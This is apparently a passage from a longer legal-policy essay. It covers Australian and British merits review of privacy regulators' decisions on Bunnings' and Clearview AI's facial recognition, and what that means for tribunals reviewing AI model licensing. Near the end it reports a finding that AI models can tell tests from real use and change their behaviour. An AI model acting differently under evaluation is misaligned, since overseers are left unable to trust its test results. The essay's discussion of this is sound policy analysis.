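In 2022 the consumer group Choice raised concerns about facial recognition in shops, and in July the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), opened an investigation. Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind ruled against Bunnings on 29 October 2024. DLA Piper's *Australia in store facial recognition tech breached Privacy Act* (2024) quotes her calling the technology "ethically challenging" and Bunnings' use of it "the most intrusive option".

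One of the 13 Australian Privacy Principles in the Privacy Act 1988 forbids organisations from collecting sensitive information about people without their consent, and biometric information counts as sensitive. Kind said in OAIC's *Bunnings breached Australians' privacy with facial recognition tool* that the law protects biometric information because "we can't change our face."

Bunnings could not practically ask everyone who entered a warehouse for consent, so it relied on two exceptions in section 16A of the Act. The first allows an organisation to collect the information if getting consent is unreasonable or impracticable and the organisation reasonably believes the collection is necessary to lessen or prevent a serious threat to life, health or safety. The second applies if the organisation has reason to suspect unlawful activity or serious misconduct relating to its own functions or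 activities, and reasonably believes that collecting the information is necessary to take appropriate action.

Kind found that neither exception applied. She also found that Bunnings had failed to tell customers properly what it was doing, had left facial recognition out of its privacy policy, and lacked adequate practices and systems for complying with the Act. In the OAIC's *Bunnings determination*, she ordered Bunnings not to repeat the conduct, to publish a statement about it and, after one year, to destroy the data it still held.

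Bunnings responded by releasing a montage of security footage showing assaults on its staff. It applied to the Administrative Review Tribunal on 25 November 2024.

### Where the tribunal agreed about the technology

The tribunal heard *Bunnings Group Limited and Privacy Commissioner* in October 2025 and gave its decision on 4 February 2026. The members sat as its Guidance and Appeals Panel, which hears cases of wider significance. The tribunal also made this a "guidance decision", so its non-judicial members must have regard to it in cases with similar facts and issues, as the law firm KWM explains in *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner*.

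Bunnings first argued that it had not "collected" anything from unmatched customers, because their data existed for only a few thousandths of a second. This argument could have ended most of the case, but the tribunal rejected it. The Act sets no minimum time, and Bunnings had captured the data for the purpose of comparing it with the watchlist.

Bunnings also argued that a picture of a face is only a raw sample until further processing turns it into biometric information. The tribunal held that a facial image is biometric information if an organisation collects it to identify people automatically. An ordinary photograph of a crowd would not necessarily count.

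The Commissioner had reached the same conclusions on both points, but the tribunal heard the arguments again, with expert evidence on how the system worked.

### What "necessary" meant, and who had to believe it

The Commissioner and the tribunal disagreed about the exceptions. Both considered whether the system was suitable for dealing with the problem, whether less intrusive alternatives existed, and whether the benefits were in proportion to the loss of privacy. According to Gilbert + Tobin, the Commissioner used these factors to decide whether collecting the faces was "necessary", while the tribunal used them to decide whether Bunnings *reasonably believed* that it was.

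The difference matters because people can reasonably believe things that turn out to be wrong. Suppose five competent security managers look at the same stores, and three conclude that facial recognition is necessary while two think more guards would be enough. A regulator deciding whether the system is necessary must choose between these views, but one deciding whether the company's belief was reasonable can agree that more guards would be enough and still find for the company.

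The tribunal took this second approach. According to KWM, it acknowledged the differing views but said it did not have to decide which was more persuasive. It had to decide whether Bunnings' view was reasonably open to the company in the circumstances, and found that it was.

The parties also disputed the meaning of "necessary". The Commissioner argued that it meant essential. Bunnings relied on guidelines from the Commissioner's own office, the OAIC, which define it as "something more than merely helpful, desirable or convenient, but not essential or indispensable". The tribunal accepted the guidelines' definition, which gives companies good reason to read such guidance closely.

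A third dispute was about which problem the system had to solve. The Commissioner wanted to measure the system against all retail crime in the stores, including crime by first-time offenders, whom a watchlist cannot identify. The tribunal accepted Bunnings' narrower description of the problem as repeat offending by known people.

The same results can look very different depending on which crimes they are measured against. Suppose a store has 100 thefts and assaults a year, people on the watchlist commit 30 of them, and the system helps staff prevent 20 of those 30. Scanning every customer then deals with a fifth of all the store's thefts and assaults, but two-thirds of those committed by repeat offenders.

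With those questions settled, the three factors went Bunnings' way:

- **Suitability.** The system had produced a significant number of matches, and Bunnings had evidence that it reduced theft.
- **Alternatives.** DMAW Lawyers' *Bunnings, Biometrics and the APPs* lists live monitoring of cameras, covert guards and staff memorising photographs. The tribunal found that none of these could consistently achieve the same result. The stores are very large, with several entrances, and they sell axes and screwdrivers.
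- **Proportionality.** The tribunal accepted that scanning everybody "involves a significant intrusion into the privacy of individuals". But the system deleted unmatched data almost at once, and the tribunal considered the risk of misuse negligible.

The tribunal found that both exceptions applied, so Bunnings had not needed consent.

### Whether this was really a fresh decision

The "reasonably open" test sounds more like judicial review than a search for the correct or preferable decision because the case involved two decisions, the Commissioner's and the company's. The tribunal reheard the Commissioner's decision in full and replaced the finding on consent without giving it special deference. But the legal question for both the Commissioner and the tribunal was about the company's belief, and it left the company some room for error. The tribunal therefore reviewed the company's decision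 fairly leniently.

The drafters of an AI statute will face the same choice of wording. In the invented licensing case, the test was whether releasing the model creates a serious risk, so a tribunal would decide for itself whether nine break-ins on 40 networks was too many. If the test were whether the developer *reasonably believes* that release creates no serious risk, the tribunal might have to accept a belief it did not share. The second test would give developers much more freedom, even with the same right of appeal.

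Lawyers disagree about whether the legal test decided the Bunnings case. Squire Patton Boggs' *Bunnings v OAIC* argues that the Commissioner had treated "reasonable belief" almost as a requirement for proof, and that the tribunal was more permissive. *When is facial recognition technology lawful*, in the Law Society of New South Wales' journal LSJ, says the tribunal affirmed the Commissioner's framework but differed on the facts.

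Both descriptions seem partly right. The tribunal kept the three factors and took a different view of how well the system suited the problem. But several of those differences followed from its answers on the law, such as the decision to look only at repeat offenders. The tribunal did not have to decide for itself whether the system was necessary, but it might still have found for Bunnings if it had, since its findings on the three factors were fairly strong.

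### Who gave evidence, and how much of it was new

Most of the evidence that helped Bunnings came from its own staff. The company's National Investigations and Security Manager explained why Bunnings thought no other measure would prevent violence and theft. Two managers described violence in their stores. One of them, Shawn Adams of the Box Hill store in Melbourne, told the tribunal that threatening or abusive behaviour occurred every two to three days on average, according to InDaily's *Bunnings hails landmark victory over use of facial tech* (2026). Bunnings also submitted case studies of the system in use, and evidence about how it had chosen the system and considered alternatives.

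This kind of evidence carried more weight than it would have under a purely objective test. The company's belief was one of the facts in dispute, so the tribunal needed to hear from the people who held it. The tribunal then compared that belief with the objective circumstances, including the level of crime.

Bunnings had already made its main arguments to the Commissioner. MinterEllison's *Bunnings under the hammer for facial recognition breach* shows that the company relied then on both exceptions and on the few milliseconds before deletion. The Commissioner also had at least some of the same evidence. Squire Patton Boggs write that she concentrated on the system's limits, such as offenders who wear balaclavas or face masks, instead of on evidence Bunnings had given her about preventing repeat offences. The managers' testimony probably made the violence more vivid, but the Commissioner had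 never denied that it happened. The reversal therefore came more from a different reading of the law and the evidence than from anything discovered between 2024 and 2026.

The tribunal could also consider only certain facts. Recent good conduct had counted in *Shi*, but here the question was what Bunnings had reasonably believed years earlier, while the system was running. Better signs in 2023 could not affect the answer. Bunnings updated its signs and privacy policy after the investigation began, but the tribunal still found that the earlier ones broke the law.

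### What the tribunal left in place

The tribunal upheld the Commissioner's three other findings, as the comparison shows.

| Question | Commissioner, 2024 | Tribunal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did Bunnings collect data from unmatched customers? | Yes | Yes |
| Were the facial images sensitive information? | Yes | Yes |
| Did Bunnings need customers' consent? | Yes | No, both exceptions applied |
| Did it notify customers properly? | No | No |
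| Did its privacy policy cover the system? | No | No |
| Did it have adequate practices and systems? | No | No |

Early signs at the entrances mentioned only video surveillance. Later signs said that surveillance "may include facial recognition". The tribunal found that the word "may" did not make clear to customers that the system was running, and that the signs did not explain what it was for.

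Bunnings left facial recognition out of its privacy policy because it thought publicity would tip off offenders. The tribunal rejected this reason because a warning can also deter them. That seems right for someone still deciding whether to shoplift, but perhaps less so for an organised gang that would cover its faces.

The third finding is the most relevant to AI developers. Bunnings never carried out a formal written assessment of privacy risks. According to Dowdle's *Facial Recognition And Privacy Law In Australia*, the Commissioner found that the company had obtained legal advice, had the responsible manager present to senior management, and trained six staff members. The tribunal also took account of access controls and a minimum security standard, but it described the company's steps as "random enquiries and actions" (quoted in National Law Review's *Mixed Blessings*, 2026). It held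 that a formal, structured and documented assessment from the outset would have been reasonable.

This finding is in some tension with the one on consent. Bunnings won on consent because it reasonably believed that the intrusion was proportionate, but it had never written down a proper analysis of the intrusion. The tribunal could reach both conclusions because it judged the belief against the facts, not against the company's paperwork. A rule requiring the belief to rest on a documented assessment would have produced a different result and given Bunnings a much stronger reason to do such an assessment.

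### The regulator's response

Both sides could present the decision as a success. The OAIC's first statement stressed the findings the tribunal had upheld. Bunnings welcomed the recognition of its safety problem and admitted that it had not got everything right. Holding Redlich, a law firm, infers that the tribunal thought the Commissioner had wrongly accused Bunnings of a disproportionate response.

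Kind could have appealed to the Federal Court on a question of law, an obvious one being the meaning of "reasonably believes", but she did not. In the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, she advised retailers to treat the case as "a useful case study, rather than a green light".

The regulator revised its guidance in July 2026. OAIC's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) now places suitability, alternatives and proportionality under the heading of reasonable belief, as the tribunal did. It tells companies to carry out a documented risk assessment before using facial recognition in any form, and to name the technology in their privacy policies. A company that wants to use it in several locations should consider whether the locations differ enough to need separate assessments.

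The guidance seems stricter about alternatives than the tribunal's reasoning. It says that companies should consider less intrusive methods that are practical and effective, whether or not they would be equally effective. The tribunal had given weight to the fact that guards and ordinary cameras could not do what facial recognition did. A regulator that loses a case can partly restore its position through guidance, because many companies will follow it without testing it in a tribunal. But guidance isn't law, and a tribunal can depart from it.

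The next test will probably be Kmart, a discount retailer that used facial recognition against refund fraud. The Commissioner considered the section 16A exceptions again in *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited (Privacy)* (Kind, 2025). Kmart has applied for review, and hearings are expected in early 2027, according to OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*. Refund fraud is much less frightening than an attack with an axe, so if the tribunal gives Kmart the same latitude, the exception will be a good deal wider than the Bunnings decision alone suggests.

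### Academic criticism and the new rollout

Margarita Vladimirova, who teaches law at Monash University, thinks the exception is already too wide. In *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*, she argues that the decision makes the collection of biometric data depend on the needs and beliefs of whoever collects it, and leaves no role for the choices of the people affected. She fears that organisations will need only "a risk-management narrative based on personal statements", and that the same logic could extend to workplaces and schools.

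Her first point is largely correct, but Parliament wrote the words "reasonably believes" and the tribunal had to apply them. Her second point goes too far, because Bunnings needed evidence of serious crime, of previous attempts at other solutions, and of a system that deleted data quickly, and the tribunal stressed how unusual its stores were. But she may understate the problem by discussing only the exception for serious threats to safety. The tribunal also accepted the exception for unlawful activity, which doesn't require danger to anyone. A shop with a bad theft problem and no violence could try to use it.

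On 1 December 2026, Bunnings announced that it would put facial recognition in most of its Australian stores, starting in South Australia in February 2027 and in Victoria from the middle of that year. Information Age's *Bunnings to scan shoppers’ faces across Australia* (2026) reports the company's figure of 8,066 threatening, aggressive or violent events in its stores in 2025–2026. The OAIC said it had played no role in endorsing or approving the plan. Digital rights groups called the technology unreliable and racist, and warned that Bunnings could use it on its own employees.

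The tribunal reviewed a system that ran in 62 stores between 2018 and 2021. It did not approve this rollout, which may differ in important ways. Bunnings now says it deletes unmatched data within two seconds. This is a maximum, so deletion may be no slower in practice than the old average of 4.17 milliseconds, but the tribunal relied heavily on deletion being almost immediate. A store with little crime might also fail a test that the original stores passed. If the Commissioner objects, she will have to make a new determination, and Bunnings can seek review of that too.

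### Clearview AI in Australia

Clearview's product is a search engine for faces. A police officer uploads a photograph of a suspect, and the software looks for the same face among the images that Clearview has copied from websites and social media. By October 2023 Clearview had more than 30 billion of these images.

In October 2021 Angelene Falk, then the Australian Information Commissioner, determined that Clearview had breached the Privacy Act, including by collecting sensitive information without consent. She ordered the company to stop collecting images of people in Australia and, within 90 days, to destroy those it already had. Clearview applied to the old Administrative Appeals Tribunal for review.

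Clearview mainly argued that Australian law did not apply to an American company with no office or paying customers in Australia. The tribunal rejected this in May 2023. It found that Clearview carried on business in Australia because copying images from servers there was part of how it made its product. It also found that Clearview had collected sensitive information without consent, and none of the exceptions that later helped Bunnings applied.

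The tribunal had published these findings but not yet made any orders when Clearview withdrew its application in August 2023. When an applicant withdraws, the law treats the tribunal as having dismissed the application without reviewing the decision. Falk's 2021 determination therefore stayed in force unchanged, and would have done so even if the tribunal had been planning to narrow her orders or give the company more time.

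In the Bunnings case, the tribunal followed its 2023 Clearview decision in holding that a facial image is biometric information when an organisation collects it for automated identification. The decision had less effect on Clearview itself. Clearview had failed to overturn the order against it, but in August 2024 Kind, by then Privacy Commissioner, announced that further action against the company was not warranted at that time, and the regulator was not going to spend more money on enforcing the order.

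### Clearview AI in Britain

The British case has lasted longer and settled less. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner fined Clearview just over £7.5 million and ordered it to delete the data of people in the UK. Clearview appealed on the merits to the First-tier Tribunal.

The tribunal did not consider the size of the fine, because it first found that British data protection law did not cover Clearview's activities. The law can apply to a foreign company that handles data about people in the UK, if this relates to monitoring their behaviour. In October 2023 the tribunal found that Clearview's activities did relate to monitoring by its clients. But it held that the law did not cover Clearview's work for those clients, which were foreign police and security agencies and their contractors. It reversed the fine and the deletion order. Clearview AI called the order "unlawful" in its press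 release, although the tribunal had not decided whether the company had treated people's data properly.

The Commissioner appealed to the Upper Tribunal, which could consider only errors of law. In October 2025 it ruled for the Commissioner. It held that selling to foreign governments does not exempt a private company from British data protection law, and that a company can monitor behaviour by gathering and organising data for later use, even if nobody is watching a particular person at the time. It sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide the rest of the appeal.

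Clearview then went to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. The appeal was about the territorial reach of data protection law, according to *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope* (Crane, 2026). Clearview argued that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The campaign group Privacy International intervened against Clearview. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the group's position that serving foreign police does not entitle a company to an exemption. No judgment had appeared by early December.

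If Clearview wins on jurisdiction, the fine and the order will probably fall without anyone having reviewed their merits. If it loses, and the Supreme Court does not take the case, the First-tier Tribunal will have to decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether £7.5 million is the right amount. That would be the first ordinary merits review of the Commissioner's decision, more than four years after the fine.

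Clearview's Canadian case went through courts instead of a merits tribunal. In 2021 the privacy commissioner of British Columbia ordered Clearview to stop collecting images of people in the province and to delete those it had. Clearview asked the courts to rule the order unreasonable. Biometric Update's *Appeals Court confirms Clearview AI biometric data collection violates BC privacy law* reports that the province's Court of Appeal refused. Clearview had argued that it could not exclude one province's residents, but Justice Karen Horsman pointed out that it had done something similar for Illinois after a lawsuit there.

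Clearview argued in all three countries that local law did not apply to it. The type of review made little difference on this question, because a merits tribunal and a court both have to decide what a statute covers. If the British case ever returns to the First-tier Tribunal, the tribunal will also have to consider whether a narrower order would be better, which the Canadian judges did not do.

### How little turned on how well the technology worked

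None of these tribunals had to resolve a serious dispute about accuracy. The Bunnings tribunal found that the system sometimes produced false matches, but staff checked them by eye and discarded them. The parties agreed that nobody could recreate a customer's face from the temporary memory. The hard questions were what "collect" and "necessary" mean, whose belief counts, and how much privacy the public should give up for safer shops. In the Clearview cases, the technology mattered mainly because the judges had to decide whether searching a database of faces amounts to monitoring people.

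The facts also mattered, and the tribunal and the Commissioner disagreed about some of them. But most were about crime, store layouts and the usefulness of security guards, which a store manager can explain to a tribunal.

The tribunal's task would have been different if the experts had disagreed about the error rate. Suppose each of the 62 stores had 2,000 visitors a day, or 124,000 in all. A system that wrongly matched one innocent visitor in 100,000 would produce about one false alert a day across the chain, while one that wrongly matched one in 1,000 would produce 124, and some of those customers would probably have an unpleasant conversation with a guard. The tribunal would then have had to work out which expert's test was better, and the answer could have changed its view of whether the system was proportionate.

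A dispute about a frontier model would often be of this second kind. The regulator and the developer might agree on what "serious risk" means but disagree about whether the model can break into nine networks or only two. The Bunnings decision is good evidence that a tribunal can interpret a statute about AI and weigh competing interests under it, but much weaker evidence that a tribunal could settle a dispute about what a model can do.

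## What evidence the tribunal sees and what the parties must disclose

A tribunal can settle a dispute about what a model can do only if it sees the relevant test results. The Bunnings tribunal could rely on experts and employees, as Pinsent Masons describe, but a frontier developer may have hundreds of test results that nobody outside the company has seen. The developer decides which to give the regulator, which to save for an appeal and which to keep to itself. The tribunal's rules on evidence affect those choices long before anyone appeals.

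### Good results, early or late

An open record lets the tribunal fill gaps in the original decision, for example with the developer's later test in the invented licensing case. But it also gives a developer a reason to hold back a good result it already has. If the regulator sees the result early, its experts have months to rerun the test, look for weaknesses and write a refusal that deals with them, but they may have only a few weeks if the result first appears in the appeal.

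A developer may be more likely to get permission if it holds a result back until the appeal. Suppose, using invented figures, that giving the result to the regulator early raises the chance of permission at the first stage from 50% to 60%. Suppose also that it helps the regulator prepare for an appeal, which cuts the developer's chance of winning one from 70% to 50%. A developer that discloses early then gets permission 80% of the time (60% at the first stage, plus half of the remaining 40%). One that waits gets it 85% of the time (50% at the first stage, plus 70% of the remaining 50%).

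With these figures, the developer therefore does better to wait until the appeal to show its good results, unless the delay destroys more than a third of the value of the release. A model can fall behind its competitors within months, so a developer that wants permission usually has a strong reason to show those results early. A company fighting a fine is in less of a hurry and has more reason to wait.

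With a closed record, the tribunal considers only the evidence the regulator had, so a developer gains nothing by saving a result for the appeal. But this can make mistakes permanent. If the regulator's engineers counted a software crash as a break-in, and the only proof of the error is a log file that nobody submitted, the tribunal cannot look at the file. It also cannot look at a new report that outsiders have learned to remove the model's filters, so a closed record sometimes protects the developer. Developers also have an incentive to give the regulator far more documents than it needs, since they might need any one of them later.

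Even with a closed record, a company can submit its best material on the last possible day, so that it enters the record but the regulator has no time to answer it. In December 2016, when Australian energy network companies could appeal on limited grounds, the country's energy ministers proposed limiting when companies could submit material to the regulator. Mondaq's *The Limited Merits Review regime for electricity and gas to be amended* (2016) reports that the ministers wanted to "remove opportunities for gaming". An AI regulator with a closed record would need a similar cut-off, some weeks before its own deadline.

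### BT v Ofcom: new evidence needs a good reason

The leading British ruling on late evidence came from a dispute over phone charges. In June 2009 BT announced new charges for connecting calls from other companies' networks to 080 numbers on its own network. The more a mobile operator charged its customers for these calls, the more it would owe BT. Four operators took the dispute to Ofcom, the communications regulator, which normally had four months to decide.

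Ofcom first told the parties that it would not consider whether BT's particular scale of charges was fair. Its draft decision, published on 23 December, did consider this and gave the parties until 12 January to comment. BT submitted reports by two economists on 27 January and revised versions on 3 February, two days before Ofcom's deadline. Ofcom replied that it did not have time to consider the reports properly, and ruled against BT.

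When BT appealed to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, it submitted new reports by the same economists as before and statements from two of its own staff. BT had previously argued that its charges might give mobile operators an incentive to cut their prices, and it now used extensive algebra to argue that they did. Ofcom wanted the tribunal to refuse such evidence except in exceptional circumstances. The tribunal admitted it and held that the circumstances were exceptional in any case. According to the tribunal's summary of the ruling, admitting new evidence did not turn the appeal into a fresh hearing, because the tribunal's job was to tell Ofcom what to do and send the case back.

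In *British Telecommunications plc v Office of Communications* (2011), the Court of Appeal upheld the tribunal's ruling. European telecoms law required an appeal that took account of "the merits of the case", and Lord Justice Toulson held that this did not mean the merits of the regulator's decision when it was made. Civil courts in England generally refuse new evidence on appeal if the party could have found it in time for the trial. He declined to apply that rule because there had been no trial. Ofcom decides these disputes on paper, so the appeal is the first chance to cross-examine a witness.

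Ofcom also argued that late evidence would undermine a system Parliament had designed to be quick. The court thought the system's speed was also a reason to allow such evidence, since a company with only a few months to respond may need the appeal to finish making its case.

BT won only a limited right to introduce new evidence. If the other side objects, the party with the new evidence must show a good reason for admitting it, and the tribunal considers whether admitting it would be in the interests of justice. It counts against the party if it could reasonably have given the evidence to the regulator, or if admitting it would cause others delay or expense. The judges refused to set a more precise test because they expected it to produce more procedural arguments than it settled.

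The tribunal would probably admit the result of a test that a developer ran two months after a refusal, because the result did not exist when the regulator decided. It would probably exclude a result the developer already had by then, unless the regulator had changed the question at the last minute, as Ofcom did. The tribunal should require dated logs to establish when the developer ran the test.

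In October 2011 the Competition Appeal Tribunal (2011) held that a party can generally submit new evidence without first asking permission, and wait for an objection. Competition Bulletin (2015) reports that the tribunal applied substantially the same test to new arguments from interveners (companies that join somebody else's appeal). Under that approach, a rival or a hospital that joined a developer's appeal could defend a refusal for reasons the regulator never gave. Parliament has since put appeals against Ofcom's telecoms decisions on judicial review principles, but the reasoning still suits tribunals that review the merits.

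The new evidence in the case also created a problem for Ofcom, which had not studied it but might have to decide on it if the tribunal sent the matter back. Ofcom therefore could not criticise the evidence too firmly without seeming to have prejudged it. The Court of Appeal suggested that Ofcom need not take part in every appeal and could sometimes leave the companies to argue the appeal between themselves. That works when several mobile operators are there to oppose BT. But a developer appealing against a refusal may have no opponent except the regulator, and if the regulator stays away, the tribunal will hear only from the developer's experts.

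### The patent boards

The boards of appeal at the European Patent Office, which hear disputes full of technical evidence, are stricter about new material. Under the Office's *Rules of Procedure of the Boards of Appeal* (2021), in force since January 2020, an appeal starts from the evidence behind the original decision. A party that adds something in its opening statement must explain why. The board may refuse the addition, and normally will if the party should have submitted it earlier.

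The rules tighten as the case goes on. After the opening statements, a party must also justify the delay, and the board considers how far the case has progressed. Once the board has summoned the parties to a hearing, or a deadline it set in writing has passed, it disregards new evidence unless the party gives cogent reasons why the circumstances are exceptional.

This fits patents better than it would fit AI models. A patent dispute usually concerns what people in a field knew on a fixed past date, whereas a model's filters and the methods for attacking them can both change in the month before a hearing. A discovery that outsiders could remove the filters ought to count as exceptional, but the developer would have a strong incentive to argue that it didn't.

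The boards' rule on costs would be easier for an AI tribunal to adopt. A board can order a party to pay the costs that its late material causes. With the same power, the tribunal could admit a test that a developer had held back and make the developer pay for the regulator to rerun it. Developers would then have less reason to hold back good evidence, and the tribunal would not have to decide the case without it.

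### What each side must hand over in Australia

The Administrative Review Tribunal can consider evidence that the regulator did not have. Its staff handbook, the *Handbook of ART Legal Procedure* (2025), calls the process "de novo review", which means deciding from the beginning. The tribunal needs the regulator's file to do this. The Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026) requires a regulator to hand over its reasons and every other relevant document it holds within 28 days of being notified of an application. The other parties normally get copies. The regulator cannot withhold any of this initial material on the ground that it contains confidential legal advice. If the regulator receives another relevant document during the case, it generally has 28 days to hand that over too.

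The regulator must also use its best endeavours to help the tribunal make the correct or preferable decision. The applicant has a lighter duty to help the tribunal achieve its general objective, which includes being fair, quick and accessible. A regulator that finds a mistake in its own test should therefore tell the tribunal, even if this helps the developer. The Act does not clearly require a developer to volunteer a bad result that would help the regulator.

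The tribunal can order a party to produce documents, and it can summon anyone it has reasonable grounds to believe has relevant information. Ignoring a summons can lead to six months in prison. Knowingly giving misleading evidence can lead to twelve months, including when the evidence is misleading because of what it leaves out. A witness who testified to two break-ins on 40 networks, knowing that another run had produced eleven, would risk the longer sentence. A developer would not commit this offence if it never mentioned the test and nobody asked about it.

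The Act also has two good solutions to the problems in the BT case. The tribunal can stop the parties from adding documents in the period before a hearing. It can also send a decision back to the regulator mid-case, set a deadline for reconsidering it, and then resume the review with whatever the regulator decides. If a developer introduced an unexpected new test, the regulator could examine it first and give the tribunal its opinion.

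### Bad results and silence

Rules about late evidence mainly affect results that a developer wants to use. A closed record pushes the developer to submit favourable test results early, but it doesn't make the developer disclose unfavourable results it intends to withhold.

A developer can give a false impression without lying by reporting only its best test result. Suppose a model has a 17.5% chance of breaking into each test network, independently of the others, so that it breaks into seven out of 40 on average. Under the regulator's guideline, more than five break-ins count as a serious risk. The model would still score five or fewer by chance in about 28% of runs. If the developer runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score, it has about an 80% chance of passing. A tribunal would need a list of every run to judge what the model can do.

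AI companies already have a good deal of freedom over what they report. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Some developers test models only with safeguards on, which makes the models look safer than they would be if someone bypassed the safeguards, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. The paper also cites the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

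According to a well-known economic argument, companies will disclose bad results even if no law requires it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. Suppose eleven developers have all run the 40-network test. One model broke into no networks, another into one, and so on up to ten. The regulator knows that every developer has a result, and each developer can either prove its result or stay silent.

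If all eleven stayed silent, the regulator would assume the average, which is five break-ins. The developers with zero to four would look better by disclosing, so they disclose. The regulator can now work out that the silent developers have between five and ten, an average of 7.5, so those with five, six and seven disclose too. The average for the remaining three is nine, so the developer with eight discloses, followed by the one with nine. Only the developer with ten is left, and the regulator can deduce its result. Economists call this unravelling.

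Voluntary disclosure stops early if some developers have nothing to disclose. If there are eleven more developers that never ran the test, and their models would also have averaged five, the regulator cannot tell them apart from developers that are withholding a result. Developers with results of zero to five still disclose, but the average among the silent is then about 5.9. A developer with six or more, which fails the regulator's guideline of five, therefore looks better if it stays silent.

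Unravelling also fails if the regulator cannot check what a developer discloses, or if the developer may have an innocent reason for silence, such as a trade secret or a test too dangerous to describe. It also requires a decision-maker who is free to assume the worst about a silent developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to show that adequate evidence supported an emergency order, and a developer's silence would be weak evidence. If a party fails without explanation to produce evidence, Australian courts can infer that the evidence would not have helped that party, but they cannot use the silence to fill a gap in the other side's proof. A tribunal that reasoned in the same way would treat the developer with ten break-ins more leniently than unravelling requires.

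A legislature could fix much of this by making every developer run a specified test and register each run before starting it. Developers could then no longer claim to have no result, so the regulator could fairly infer that an undisclosed result was unfavourable. It would also help if the developer had to prove that its model was safe enough, instead of the regulator having to prove that it wasn't.

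### How large a penalty would deter concealment

If developers still gain by concealing bad results, the law needs a penalty that outweighs the gain. The figures in this example are invented. A developer has one bad test result for a model whose release would be worth $500 million to it. Disclosing the result would cut the chance of approval from 0.9 to 0.6. The application is therefore worth $450 million on average if the developer stays silent and $300 million if it discloses, a difference of $150 million. If the chance of discovery is 0.3, a fine deters concealment only if 0.3 times the fine is more than $150 million, so the fine must exceed $500 million, the full value of the release.

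New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million. A fine of that size would cost the developer $300,000 on average, against a gain of $150 million, and would not deter concealment even if discovery were certain. The FRONTIER Act would cap penalties for breaches of its reporting rules at $1 million per violation per day, so one violation would have to continue for 500 days for the penalty to reach $500 million.

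But this calculation assumes that the developer keeps its permission after the discovery. If the regulator withdraws permission before the developer has earned anything, silence is worth 0.7 times $450 million, or $315 million. That is just $15 million more than honesty is worth, so a fine above $50 million would deter silence.

| Chance of discovery | Fine must exceed, if the developer keeps its permission | Fine must exceed, if it loses permission before earning anything |
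|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $1.5 billion | $1.05 billion |
| 0.3 | $500 million | $50 million |
| 0.5 | $300 million | No fine needed |

Discovery would usually come after the developer had earned part of the money, so the right figure lies between the two columns. A regulator that cannot impose enormous fines can still do a lot by withdrawing permission quickly and making discovery more likely, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Prison sentences for individuals could also help, because the engineer who has to give evidence about the tests is unlikely to receive much of the $150 million.

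### When concealment works, who appeals?

If a regulator approves a model because it never saw a bad result, the developer has no reason to appeal, and the regulator will not challenge its own approval. The hidden result can reach a tribunal only if the approval is reviewable and somebody else has standing to challenge it.

Under the Australian Act, anyone whose interests are affected by a reviewable decision can apply for review. An organisation also qualifies if the decision relates to a matter within its objects or purposes. A charity whose constitution mentions AI safety might therefore qualify more easily than a hospital, which would have to explain how the release affects it.

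Time is a bigger obstacle, because the usual deadline for applying can be as short as 28 days after the decision, although the tribunal can extend it. Few outsiders would learn within 28 days about a test that the regulator had missed. The regulator's file would not contain the result, so the applicant would need a leak, or enough information to persuade the tribunal to issue a summons. Most test results that tribunals see will probably come from developers appealing against refusals, who will choose the results that help them.

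### Tests that outsiders cannot repeat

A tribunal also has to decide how much to trust the results it sees. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the hardest for outsiders to reproduce. One of its examples is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute and another British research centre evaluated the model independently. But key parts of the risk assessment were redacted, and third parties could not reproduce the main safety claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider this the most cooperative disclosure of its kind at the time, so a tribunal should expect less from most developers.

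A tribunal could use the standard that McCaslin and colleagues propose as a checklist. It covers chemical and biological tests, but most of it also applies to cyberattack tests. A developer should report the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were on, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the result. In the licensing case, such a report would show at once that the regulator's nine break-ins and the developer's two came from tests with different safeguards.

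Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as a method that makes a model effective at hacking. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give these details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in its report. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure for research papers: evidence that is safe to publish, evidence that only confidential reviewers can see, and restricted evidence that even those reviewers cannot see. Authors could mention restricted evidence as background but could not use it to claim that a model was safe enough to release.

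The same rule would work well in a tribunal. A developer that refused to show the members a test, even in private, could not use that test to prove that its model was below a threshold. The rule would not make developers reveal results they want to hide, so a duty to disclose would still be needed.

Even a detailed report is often a poor substitute for rerunning the test. The Australian tribunal can summon a person to produce a "document or thing", and under the Act "produce" includes permitting access. If a model counts as a thing, the tribunal could perhaps order a developer to let an expert test it on the developer's servers, without giving anybody a copy. However, Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that models can now tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, so a second laboratory could rerun a test and get the same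 falsely reassuring result.

### Trade secrets and closed hearings

The Australian tribunal normally holds its hearings in public, but it can close all or part of one. It can also restrict who sees a document, including by withholding it from another party. Before it does so, it must consider the value of openness, the harm that disclosure might cause and how confidential the information is. Breaking a restriction is an offence with a maximum sentence of twelve months.

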